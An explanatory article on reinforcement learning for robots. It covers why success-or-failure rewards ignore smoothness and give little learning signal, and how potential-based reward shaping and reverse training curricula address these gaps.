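# Why sparse task rewards miss style and smoothness, and how reward shaping and training curricula fill the gap

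## What a success-or-failure reward says, and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Engineers use this method to train robots, game characters and large language models.

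The simplest reward a task designer can choose depends only on the outcome, such as 1 if a robot arm has put the cup on the shelf and 0 if it has not. Researchers call this a sparse reward because it is zero almost everywhere. A dense reward varies from step to step, for example with the distance between the hand and the shelf. A sparse reward is easy to write down and leaves little room for dispute, but it doesn't distinguish a graceful success from a violent one, since both receive 1. It also gives the agent almost no information about how to improve while successes are rare.

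### Policies, episodes and returns

The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. It is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. During training the policy is random so that the agent tries different things, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. An episode is one attempt, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. The starting states follow an initial-state distribution. For example, the cup might stand anywhere on the table, with the arm always at rest above it.

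The return is the total reward of an episode, often with later rewards discounted. The designer picks a discount factor $\gamma$ no greater than 1, and a reward that arrives after $k$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The goal of training is to maximize the expected return $J(\theta)$, the average return over all the episodes the current policy might produce.

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of lecture notes, writes the probability of a whole episode as a product, which begins

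$$P(\text{episode}) = \rho_0(s_0) \times \pi_\theta(a_0 \mid s_0)\, P(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0) \times \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid s_1)\, P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \times \cdots$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the initial-state distribution, the $\pi_\theta$ factors are the policy's action probabilities, and the remaining factors are the physics, which determine how likely each next state is after each action. Training changes only the policy. A designer working in a simulator can also change $\rho_0$.

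### Why all successes tie

Take a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Every episode then has a return of 1 or 0, and

$$J(\theta) = 1 \cdot P(\text{success}) + 0 \cdot P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{success}).$$

A success-or-failure reward ignores everything about the movement except whether it succeeded. If one policy moves the cup onto the shelf smoothly and another flings the arm about, but both succeed 90 times in 100, they have the same expected return. Neither further training nor a better algorithm will distinguish them under this reward. Which one an engineer gets depends on what the agent happens to find first.

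Discounting breaks the tie in favour of faster movements, so the choice of discount factor $\gamma$ can decide how fast a robot moves. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a success after 60 steps is worth $0.99^{60} \approx 0.547$, and a success after 100 steps is worth 0.366. (For a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, these are movements of 1.2 and 2 seconds.) Even if the quicker movement succeeds only 70% of the time, its expected return is 0.383, which still beats a 100-step movement that never fails. This preference for speed weakens as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the two successes are worth 0.942 and 0.905, so the quicker movement has to succeed more than 96% of the time to beat a slower one that never fails.

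### Measuring smoothness

Velocity is the rate of change of position, acceleration is the rate of change of velocity, and jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, measured in metres per second cubed. A passenger in a braking train feels the steady deceleration as a push, and the jerk as a lurch when the brakes engage or release. If a robot arm follows the same path in half the time, its velocity doubles, its acceleration quadruples and its jerk increases eightfold, so discounting, which favours finishing sooner, can make the motion much less smooth.

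Human movement offers some support for using jerk to measure smoothness. Patwardhan, Schofield and colleagues (2026) note in *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* that people's movements often follow the paths predicted by the minimum-jerk model, which picks the smoothest route between two points. However, jerk is awkward to compute on a real robot because it takes three rounds of differences between successive position readings, and each round amplifies the sensor noise. That is one reason to penalise something simpler, such as the change in velocity from one step to the next.

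In *Incorporating Human Priors into Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2020), Flageat, Arulkumaran and Bharath trained a simulated three-joint arm to reach points in a plane. They warn that smoothness "will not necessarily emerge" from rewards for task success alone. Their task reward was dense, since at each step the arm earned the fraction of the distance it had just covered. But these fractions summed to exactly 1 in every successful episode, so all successful episodes earned the same total before discounting. They then retrained the arm with one extra cost at a time subtracted from the reward.

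They scored the results with several measures from the study of human movement. The first is the number of peaks in the hand's speed, which is close to one for a practised human reach. The second is jerk, rescaled by the movement's duration and peak speed. The third, spectral arc length, is the length of the curve that shows which frequencies make up the speed profile, and it is longer for jittery movements. Lower values mean smoother movement on all three, and the figures are averages over a grid of targets.

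| Movement | Speed peaks | Rescaled jerk | Spectral arc length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 1.25 | 0.018 | 2.4 |
| Random actions | 11.19 | 117.7 | 8.43 |
| Task reward only | 3.9 | 16.1 | 6.59 |
| With a cost on duration | 2.3 | 0.06 | 5.81 |
| With a cost on energy | 1.9 | 0.04 | 4.54 |
| With a cost on changes in hand velocity | 1.7 | 0.05 | 4.30 |

The arm trained on the task reward alone learned to reach, but it moved badly. The 16.1 in the jerk column probably exaggerates how badly, since individual movements ranged from 0 to 800 and a few very jerky ones must account for much of that figure. Still, the other two columns also show that it moved badly.

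The duration cost rewards haste, but surprisingly it made the arm's motion smoother. Jerk fell partly because its measure grows with the square of the duration, but the speed peaks also fell, from 3.9 to 2.3. Plausibly, the arm dithered without this cost, and the pressure to finish removed the dithering before causing any roughness of its own. Haste and roughness are therefore different, and an engineer should not use one as a measure of the other.

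### How smooth do people want a robot to be?

If everyone wanted robots to move the same way, a designer could reuse one jerk penalty everywhere. Hertel, Nguyen, Cabrera and Azadeh at the University of Massachusetts Lowell tested that idea in 2026 with a real robot arm and household tasks such as putting a dish into a dishwasher and closing its door.

A participant first demonstrated the task. The robot then reproduced it in variants from the Pareto front, the set of options in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Over a series of interactions, it estimated which trade-off between objectives the person preferred, and it tried to reuse that estimate for the next task. A first study, in which 10 people chose among a limited set of options, checked that the objectives and the Pareto-front options made sense. In the main study, 20 people explored the range of options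 for several tasks.

According to ELSP's summary of *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, the preferred smoothness differed significantly from task to task and also varied between people. Participants generally preferred smooth execution, and they wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had when demonstrating the task. This makes it harder to avoid specifying the desired smoothness by having the robot copy human demonstrations.

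The study covered only twenty people using one robot arm on short tasks, and preferences might differ for a humanoid robot or a longer job. But a few tasks are enough to show that smoothness preferences depend on the task. The designer therefore has to find out how much smoothness users want for a given task and specify it, because it cannot be worked out from the definition of success.

### When no attempt succeeds

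The second gap concerns how the agent learns at all, and it would remain even if nobody cared how the robot moved.

Many training algorithms are policy-gradient methods: they estimate the gradient of $J(\theta)$, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the expected return fastest, and take a step that way. Lee derives the gradient from the product formula above. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the physics do not contain $\theta$, so they drop out, which leaves

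$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G \times (g_0 + g_1 + g_2 + \cdots)\,\big],$$

where $G$ is the return of the episode, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the action at step $t$. The sum is the direction that would make the actions of that episode more probable. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, multiplies each direction by the return of its episode, and averages.

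This formula works well with success-or-failure rewards because it never differentiates the reward, so a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 works as well as a smooth one. The drawback is that only the return distinguishes one episode from another. If every episode in the batch fails, every $G$ is 0 and so is the estimate. An episode in which the arm drops the cup a centimetre short of the shelf then contributes nothing, just like one in which the arm never touches the cup.

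In a successful episode with no discounting, the return $G = 1$ weights every action equally, so the update makes both the useful lift and the pointless twitch more probable. Only averaging over many episodes can distinguish lifts that raise the chance of success from twitches that lower it, and even averaging will never eliminate the twitches that do no harm.

Suppose an untrained policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that a batch of 1,000 episodes includes at least one success is $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or 9.5%, so the agent learns nothing from more than nine batches in ten. It takes about 6,900 episodes to have an even chance of a single success, and about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. Many algorithms also subtract a baseline, a forecast of the return from the current state, to make the gradient estimate less noisy. Lee shows that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged.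 An agent that has only ever failed will learn to forecast zero, so the baseline cannot supply the missing information.

Success rates as low as 1 in 10,000 can arise easily. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) solves a small mathematical model in which an agent chooses a series of velocities and earns a reward for ending up close to a target, minus a penalty for effort. Learning time depends mainly on the distance between the target and the place where the untrained agent ends up, measured in units of an effective target width that combines the size of the rewarded region with the spread of the agent's random exploration. Within about one width, learning is fast. Further out, the learning time grows roughly as $e^{d^2/2}/d^2$, where $d$ is the distance. Going from four widths to five multiplies it by about 58, and from four to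 six by nearly 10,000. The number of time steps in the episode has no comparable effect.

Their model also applies to successes that earn equal reward. The agent learned to hit the target first and then straightened its path at a rate proportional to the effort penalty. If that penalty is zero in their equations, the straightening stops, so an agent that reaches the target by a crooked route keeps that route. The model is deliberately simple, with a linear policy and separate parameters for each time step. A neural network uses the same parameters at every step, so it might happen to move somewhat more smoothly, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

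### Comparing attempts with one another

Some newer methods replace the forecast with a direct comparison between attempts. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for language models that researchers also use for robots, the agent makes several attempts from the same start, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the group's average reward. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a group in which every attempt fails teaches the agent nothing, because every attempt equals the average.

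Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give the probability of such an empty group. For a success rate $p$ and groups of $G$ attempts (here $G$ is a number of attempts, not a return) it is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With eight attempts and a success rate of 1%, that comes to 92%. At a success rate of 50% it is under 1%.

The formula is symmetrical, so at a success rate of 99%, 92% of groups again give no signal, this time because every attempt succeeds. Once the agent succeeds every time, the comparison yields no signal at all, and any roughness left in the movement stays. The plain policy gradient does slightly worse, because when all returns equal 1 the expected update is zero, but each batch still changes the parameters at random. With discounting, the returns still differ by duration, so the remaining pressure is towards speed.

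Average success rates understate the problem. If an agent always solves one task and never solves another, its average success rate is 50%, but neither task gives any signal. Nie and colleagues measured this on a language model learning school mathematics. Based on the average success rate, 56% of groups of two should have been empty, but 90% were. In a training run with groups of four, 69% were empty (about 55% all wrong and 14% all right).

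*Physical Canvas* (2026) describes robot training that makes eight attempts per starting condition and discards any group in which all eight fail or all eight succeed. This saves computation on the update but creates no new information. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to debugging this kind of training, lists the variation within groups among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero.

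Nie and colleagues scored every success +1 and every failure −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. With groups of four, this raised test accuracy from 28.4% to 73.8%, because a group of failures now pushes the model away from what it has just tried. Doubling the group size under the standard method did even better, at 81.7%. The fixed scores do nothing for style, though, because all attempts in a group of successes still get the same score.

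### Two remedies

A designer can add terms to the reward, or change the states in which episodes start.

Changing the starting states addresses only the missing signal. Suppose the arm starts with the cup already in its grip, just below the shelf, and succeeds one time in ten from there. A thousand episodes now contain about a hundred successes, and 57% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. The reward has not changed, so all successes still score the same, although the agent may settle on a different one. The arm must eventually do the whole task, so the designer has to return to the original starting states; a reverse curriculum does this in stages as the agent improves. Lee advises continuing to train on some of the earlier cases, since the policy can otherwise forget them. Vastola and Rajan found a similar benefit from widening the agent's exploration when it was far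 from the target and narrowing it later. Learning time then grew with the cube of the distance instead of exponentially.

Added reward terms can address either gap. Flageat and colleagues separate costs that aid learning from costs that favour policies with desirable properties. The first kind is a progress term, such as a reward for getting closer to the shelf, which should help the agent find success without changing which behaviour is best. The second kind is a style term, such as a penalty on jerk, which is meant to change which behaviour is best. A learner that always finds the optimum would therefore behave the same if the progress term were removed, but not if the style term were.

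Rewards used in practice often combine a term for success with terms for how the task is done. *GLST* (2026), a robot navigation system, gives a bonus for reaching the goal, a constant penalty per time step, and penalties on speed, sideways motion and abrupt changes of action. Because the time penalty encourages speed while the speed penalty discourages it, the trained robot's pace depends on the ratio of their weights.

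When successful attempts earn equal reward, even a very small style term is enough to decide between them, because any consistent preference breaks a tie. With discounting or a time penalty, faster successes earn more, and the style term has to outweigh that difference. In the example with $\gamma = 0.99$, slowing down from 60 steps to 100 lowers the return by 0.18, so the arm will not slow down if doing so reduces its smoothness penalty by less than that.

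Giving a style reward too much weight is worse than giving it too little. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes a game character that earned reward for reaching a goal quickly and learned to scrape along the walls. The researchers added a reward for keeping away from walls. With the weights badly set, the character went to the point furthest from any wall, stayed there, and ignored the goal.

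Style terms can also make a sparse reward harder to learn from. Suppose a success earns 1, the arm succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and each attempt incurs 0.001 in movement penalties. The average reward per attempt is then 0.0001, a tenth of the penalty, so training will teach the arm to stand still. At a success rate of 90%, the same penalty would be negligible. Flageat and colleagues did not have this problem at any of the three weights they tried, from 0.01 to 0.5, but their arm earned reward for every bit of progress. A designer with a sparse reward may need to get the robot succeeding before adding style terms, as with the simulated table tennis arm that needed both remedies.

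A progress term meant only to help the agent learn can change which behaviour is best. If the agent earns reward each time it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing when it moves away, it can earn more by circling than by reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping prevents this by adding only the discounted change in some function of the state.

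## The bicycle that was rewarded for approaching its goal

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), working at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Under an early version of their reward, the agent rode in circles to collect the reward for progress, and this is the best-known case of that failure. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved which added rewards are safe from this kind of failure whatever the task.

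### Learning to balance and to steer

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing task on its own. At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, the lean's first and second derivatives, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight sideways. The only reward was a penalty for falling over. The simulated bicycle had a vertical front fork, which simplified the equations but made the task harder for the agent.

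In one training run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. Across 40 agents, each fell about 500 times on average before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

A penalty for falling is sparse, but it gives an untrained agent more to learn from than a reward for reaching a distant goal. Every early ride ends in a fall, and with discounting a later fall brings a smaller penalty, so the agent can tell better rides from worse ones. If the only reward is for reaching a goal 1 km away, all of those rides receive zero reward. Martin (2003) used the same riding task in *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm* and found that a bicycle whose rider does nothing falls over after 1.74 seconds on average.

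Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added shaping rewards for the ride to the goal. According to Martin, their agent took 1,700 episodes to ride stably and 4,200 to reach the goal for the first time. The 500 falls in the balancing task happened without shaping, but comparing them with the 1,700 episodes does not isolate the effect of shaping, because the second agent also had to learn where to go.

How much help the task requires depends on the learner. Martin tried policies that were weighted sums of measurements such as the lean and the angle to the goal, with randomly drawn weights. About 0.55% consistently reached the goal, or 0.30% when the second derivative of the lean was left out. More than half of the successful policies rode a path within 1% of the length of the best reported solutions. A few hundred random guesses were therefore enough to find a nearly optimal rider, while Randløv and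 Alstrøm's learner needed thousands of guided episodes. Two decades after their experiment, a single agent trained with newer algorithms learned to balance and steer to the target without their kind of shaping.

### Why circling paid

In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

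Half of every such circle brings the bicycle closer to the goal. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for moving away, each lap of a circle with a 50-metre radius earns the reward for 100 metres of progress, so ten laps earn as much as riding the whole kilometre. Circles of a certain radius are also very stable for a bicycle, so riding them helped the agent avoid losing reward by falling.

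*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the work of Ng and colleagues, gives a small numerical example. Four positions in a row lead to a goal. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal gives 100. Riding directly from the first position to the goal therefore earns a total of 97. Moving one position forward and then back earns −2, so the agent has no reason to wander.

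Suppose the agent also receives 3 for every move between positions in the right direction. It then gains 2 by moving forward and still loses 1 by moving backward, so going forward and back gains it 1. The direct ride earns 106, but each such detour adds 1, so without discounting or a time limit, the agent does best by never finishing.

Discounting can hide the problem. Suppose the bicycle is at the last position before the goal, where it can either collect the goal reward of 100 or turn back and ride back and forth forever. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, riding forever is worth about 49, so the agent heads for the goal, but with $\gamma = 0.999$ it is worth about 499, so the agent never finishes. Raising $\gamma$ to make a distant goal count for more can therefore stop the agent from reaching it.

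### Charging for retreat

Ng and colleagues' solution starts from a potential, a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, such as how far along the route the bicycle is. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the designer adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the task reward. Their theorem is that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

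The proof consists of adding up the rewards of one episode. Let the episode run from $s_0$ to $s_T$, with task rewards $r_0, r_1, \ldots$ and an original return of $G$. The return with shaping is

$$G' = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = G + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\big].$$

The last sum begins $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \cdots$. Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, leaving

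$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the only change to the return is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy doesn't affect where an episode starts, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of all policies stays the same. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

In the example, Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, gives the goal a potential of 9 as well, and uses no discounting. A forward move still gains 3, but a backward move now loses 3.

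| | Task reward only | With 3 added for approaching | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward move | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Backward move | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One forward and one back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Direct ride to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ride with ten detours | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the potential, a detour lowers the total reward by 2, just as it did under the task reward alone. Every ride from the first position to the goal earns 9 more than before, whatever route it takes.

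The theorem allows any potential, but some help more than others. The ideal potential is the best expected return achievable from each state. With it, the agent needs to look only one step ahead, because the potential already accounts for everything later. A designer rarely knows this function but can often approximate it. In a grid world where each step earns a reward of −1 and each attempted step toward the goal makes about 0.8 steps of progress on average, a reasonable estimate is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A poor potential doesn't change the optimal policy but can make learning it slower.

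### Conditions that are easy to break

The potential must be a function of the state. If a designer wants it to depend on how abruptly a robot changes its commands, the state has to include the previous command.

The shaping term must also use the same discount factor as the learner. A common shortcut is to add the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Compared with the correct term, this gives the agent an extra $(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$ at every step, a small reward for being in a state with high potential. An agent that waits forever in a state with a potential of 9 collects a discounted total of 9 from this extra reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) used a plain difference to reward a mobile robot for progress along a planned path, while discounting later rewards. The extra reward is probably harmless there because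 reaching the goal gave a reward of 100, but the theorem does not strictly cover this case.

The more important condition is that the potential must be zero wherever an episode can end, including in a fall. Klassen's example has a potential of 9 at the goal, which is harmless because there is no discounting and every finished ride ends at that goal. A nonzero final potential can do harm once episodes can end in different places.

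Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, there is no discounting, and the potential is 10 times the fraction of the route covered. One policy reaches the goal half the time and otherwise falls a fifth of the way along. Another always falls nine tenths of the way along. The first is better, with an expected task return of 0.5 against 0. But if each ride keeps the potential of its last state, the first policy earns an average of 6.5 and the second earns 9. Setting the potential to zero at the end removes the accumulated shaping reward in the last step and restores the original returns of 0.5 and 0.

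The potential must also be zero at a timeout if the learner treats the timeout as the end of the episode. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero as long as the potential is bounded. Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually ends the episode.

Shaping that meets the end condition can help only some algorithms. It can help those that update their estimates after each step, such as the Sarsa algorithm that Randløv and Alstrøm used. In GRPO, it adds the same constant to every attempt in a group, so a group of failures still gives no signal. If the designer lets failed attempts keep their final potential, a group of failures does give a signal, but the guarantee no longer holds.

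### Why a style term cannot have the same guarantee

Suppose two successful movements from the same start, one smooth and one jerky, each earn 1. After potential-based shaping, both earn $1 - \Phi(s_0)$. A designer could choose a potential that is lower when the arm shakes, but the arm would lose reward when the shaking started and get it back when the shaking stopped. The total would not depend on how much the arm shook.

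The guarantee therefore excludes style terms, which have to change the ranking of policies. Potential-based shaping can still influence which of several equally good policies the agent finds. For a learner that stores an estimated value for each action in a table, it has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial estimates, so it changes where learning starts but gives the agent no lasting reason to prefer smoothness.

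Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. If the designer can assume nothing about the task, any added reward that is not potential-based (apart from one that simply rescales the original reward) may make a suboptimal policy look best. It need not do so in a given task. Martin penalized a bicycle agent at each step by the square of its angle to the goal plus ten times the square of its lean. This reward is not potential-based, yet after 40 to 60 falls the agent could ride stably, and it soon rode directly to the goal in nearly the shortest possible time. Circling scored poorly because an agent spends half of each circle facing away from the goal, where the penalty is large. By contrast, Randløv and Alstrøm's trained agents still tended to circle while drifting towards the goal, and covered about 7 km to reach a point 1 km away.

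A designer who adds a style term to the reward has to test whether the agent will still do the task. Freitag and colleagues added a penalty for large actions to a set of standard simulated control tasks. When the penalty's weight was high, agents trained on the full reward from the beginning often learned to avoid the penalty and neglected the task.

The remedy they tested was to train first on the task reward and any progress terms, then switch to the full reward once the policy had learned enough. This maintained or improved task performance in almost all cases, and it helped most when the penalty had a high weight. Erasing the stored experience at the switch made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from the network weights learned in the first phase. Because the final reward function was the same with and without the switch, agents trained on the full reward from the beginning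 had neglected the task even though a better solution was available.

### Putting comfort inside the potential

In *HPRS* (hierarchical potential-based reward shaping), Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) tried to get style from potential-based shaping anyway. The designer sorts requirements into three classes: safety, which the agent must never violate; a single target, which it must reach; and comfort, which it should satisfy as often as possible without compromising the other two.

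Their main example is a car on a walled track. It must not hit the walls, and its target is to complete a lap. The five comfort requirements are to stay near the centre line, stay above a minimum speed and below a maximum speed, keep the steering angle small, and change the controls smoothly. The software scores each requirement in the current state from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully satisfied. It then multiplies each score by the scores of all the more important requirements. With $S$ for safety, $T$ for the target and $C_1$ to $C_5$ for comfort, the potential is

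$$\Phi = S + S\,T + S\,T\,(C_1 + C_2 + C_3 + C_4 + C_5).$$

If the safety score drops to 0, the whole potential drops to 0, so no amount of comfort can make up for a crash. Comfort also counts for more as the car approaches its target. The designer ranks the requirements and does not have to choose a weight for each.

Suppose the car is halfway round the lap, with $S = 1$, $T = 0.5$ and comfort scores that add up to 4. Its potential is 3.5. If it swerves and the comfort total falls to 2, the potential falls to 2.5 and the car loses 1, which it gets back when the steering settles. The total for the lap is the same as if it had never swerved, unless the swerve affected progress or safety. Berducci and colleagues prove that their shaping preserves the optimal policy in undiscounted episodes, so comfort cannot affect which policy is best in them.

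They nevertheless found more comfortable behaviour in their experiments. They tested the method on eight simulated tasks, including driving, landing a spacecraft and walking on two or four legs, and trained ten agents per task with each reward. The method learned faster than the alternatives and matched or beat rewards hand-written by experts. Adding up the requirements with fixed weights worked on some tasks but did poorly on harder ones such as the two-legged walker.

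To isolate the effect of the comfort requirements, they also trained agents without them and measured how much of the time each requirement held. Including the comfort requirements improved the results in every task. Some requirements were almost always met either way, while others were met significantly more of the time. In the driving tasks, the cars steered less sharply and changed their controls more smoothly. The researchers then ran the driving policies on real one-tenth-scale race cars. One car completed a lap smoothly, and in a separate test a car followed another at a comfortable distance.

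Several explanations could reconcile these results with the theorem. Many policies may earn the same task reward, and the comfort terms may lead the agent to a smoother one. Training may also have stopped before the agents reached an optimal policy, in which case the theorem does not determine how they behave.

The implementation could also create a real incentive for comfort. If the training algorithm discounts later rewards but the shaping term is a plain difference in potential, the agent earns an extra $(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$ at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the car in the example would earn an extra 0.035 per step while driving comfortably and 0.025 while swerving. A non-zero potential at the end of the episode would also reward finishing in a comfortable state, but not driving comfortably until then.

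The comparison with and without comfort does not distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to a designer because comfort that comes from incomplete training may disappear with more training, while an incentive left over from discounting would persist. If comfort has to last, it is safer to add a separate style term for it and test that term's weight.

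## Robot arms that start training next to the goal

A simulator can put a robot arm in any position before an episode begins, so a designer can start early episodes close to the goal. *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these as temporary, easier starts that leave the reward, the training algorithm and the learner unchanged. Access to such starts improved learning across six navigation and manipulation settings.

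Suppose a task has four stages (reaching, grasping, carrying and inserting), and an untrained arm gets through each by luck one time in ten. These chances multiply, so from the ordinary start the arm succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and most batches of episodes contain no successes to learn from. If episodes start with the object already at the hole, the arm succeeds one time in ten. Once it can insert reliably, the designer starts episodes at the carrying stage. The arm again succeeds about one time in ten, because carrying is now the only stage it has to get through by luck.

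Designers also choose the starting conditions when they start a walking robot's training attempts in poses from motion-capture clips, or narrow the range of balls thrown to a table tennis arm.

### Growing outward from the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, automated the choice of starts. Their method needs one example of the finished task, such as a key in its final position in a lock, and then repeats four steps:

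1. Reset the simulator to one of the current starts (initially the finished state) and apply 50 random actions, saving every state along the way. Repeat until there are 10,000 states.
2. Draw 200 of these states at random, and add 100 starts that were useful earlier so that the policy does not forget them.
3. Train the policy on episodes from these starts, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.
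4. Keep the starts from which the policy succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and go back to step 1 with those.

The method uses random walks because any state the arm reaches by moving is physically possible, whereas adding noise directly to the joint angles would often leave part of the arm inside the table. Step 4 concentrates training on starts from which the arm sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because these give the most signal.

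The two hardest of the four simulated tasks used a seven-jointed arm. In one, the arm had to slide a tight-fitting ring down a 15 cm peg. In the other, it had to insert a key at a particular angle, turn it 90 degrees clockwise, push it forward and turn it back. Episodes could start anywhere within 40 cm of the goal.

When Florensa and colleagues drew starts evenly from this whole range, the arm succeeded in about 10% of attempts on the ring task and 2% on the key task. Even these low rates overstate what it learned, because the ring was already on the peg in 14% of the test starts and the key was somewhere in the keyhole in 22%, and the arm succeeded only when the task was nearly done. With the reverse curriculum, it succeeded from a wide range of distant starts on both tasks, which the standard methods of 2017 could not do. Skipping step 4 and expanding from every start slowed learning,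 but still worked better than having no curriculum.

They also tried a progress term, a penalty on the distance to the goal. It made little difference on the ring task and considerably worsened performance on the key task, probably because the key has to turn away from its final angle partway through, which the penalty discourages.

The method requires that random actions can connect the goal to every ordinary starting state. Placing a ring on a peg meets this requirement because the arm can shake the ring off again, but breaking an egg does not because random actions can't make the egg whole.

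### Stacking bricks with staged rewards

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) combined hand-picked starting states with a dense reward. A simulated arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. At each step it could earn 0.125 for having its fingers around the brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table, or 1 for having the bricks stacked. The fullest version of the reward also rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the held brick approached the other one.

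Ten agents trained in each condition. In some conditions, every episode started with both bricks on the table, while in others, some episodes started with a brick already in the gripper.

| Reward for | Bricks always start on the table | Brick sometimes starts in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking only | No learning | No learning |
| Grasping and stacking | Slowly learns to grasp | Some agents learn to stack |
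| Reaching, grasping and stacking | Grasps sooner, does not stack | Better than from the table |
| All three, plus the smooth terms | Learns to stack | Learns to stack faster and more reliably |

The researchers then started episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task. With these starts, the reward for stacking was enough by itself, and every agent learned within 1 million steps, which is less than an hour of experience on 16 simulated robots. Learning from the table with the full reward had taken up to 10 million steps. The comparison leaves out the work of obtaining the first controller, but it shows that well-spread starts can replace a carefully built reward. The trained stacking policy succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starts.

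The reward design had failed in several ways. In the best-known failure, the agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues attribute this to a grasping reward calculated from the wrong reference point on the brick. If that point is on the underside, for example, turning the brick upside down raises the point without a grasp. The reward was misspecified because the agent could earn it without doing what the designers wanted.

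In another failure, the agent held the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Holding the brick earns 0.25 at every step. If a failed attempt to place it leaves the agent with no reward, trying is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time, and an agent that never tries will not reach that success rate. Starting some episodes just before the placement lets the agent practice it. In a third failure, the agent used a grasp that earned the grasping reward but was unsuitable for stacking.

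The agent received these staged rewards simply for being in a state, which gave it a lasting incentive to hold the brick. Potential-based shaping would have avoided this incentive.

### Working back along a demonstration

A random walk reaches awkward configurations, such as a firm grasp on a small block, only by chance. Demonstrations pass through these configurations, so later methods started training episodes from recorded states. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (Hermann, Argus and colleagues, 2019) used ten demonstrations per task. It started episodes near the end of the recordings, moved the starting point earlier when the success rate rose above 60%, and moved it later when the rate fell below 40%.

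*Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demo Efficiency* (Tao, Shukla and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, RFCL, that gives each demonstration its own starting point because some are harder to learn from than others. *FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) adapts RFCL to simulators that run about a thousand copies of a task at once on a graphics card.

A demonstration is a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$ that ends in success. The algorithm first sets a start step $t$ to $T$. It begins each episode by resetting the simulator to $s_{t+k}$, where $k$ is a random offset of zero or more steps, so the agent also practises slightly easier starts. When the last $m$ episodes from exactly $s_t$ have all succeeded, the algorithm lowers $t$ by $\delta$. FlashRFCL uses $m = 10$ and $\delta = 4$, so $t$ reaches 0 after 25 reductions on a 100-step demonstration.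 Once the agent succeeds from $s_0$, it has solved the task from that demonstration's starting state.

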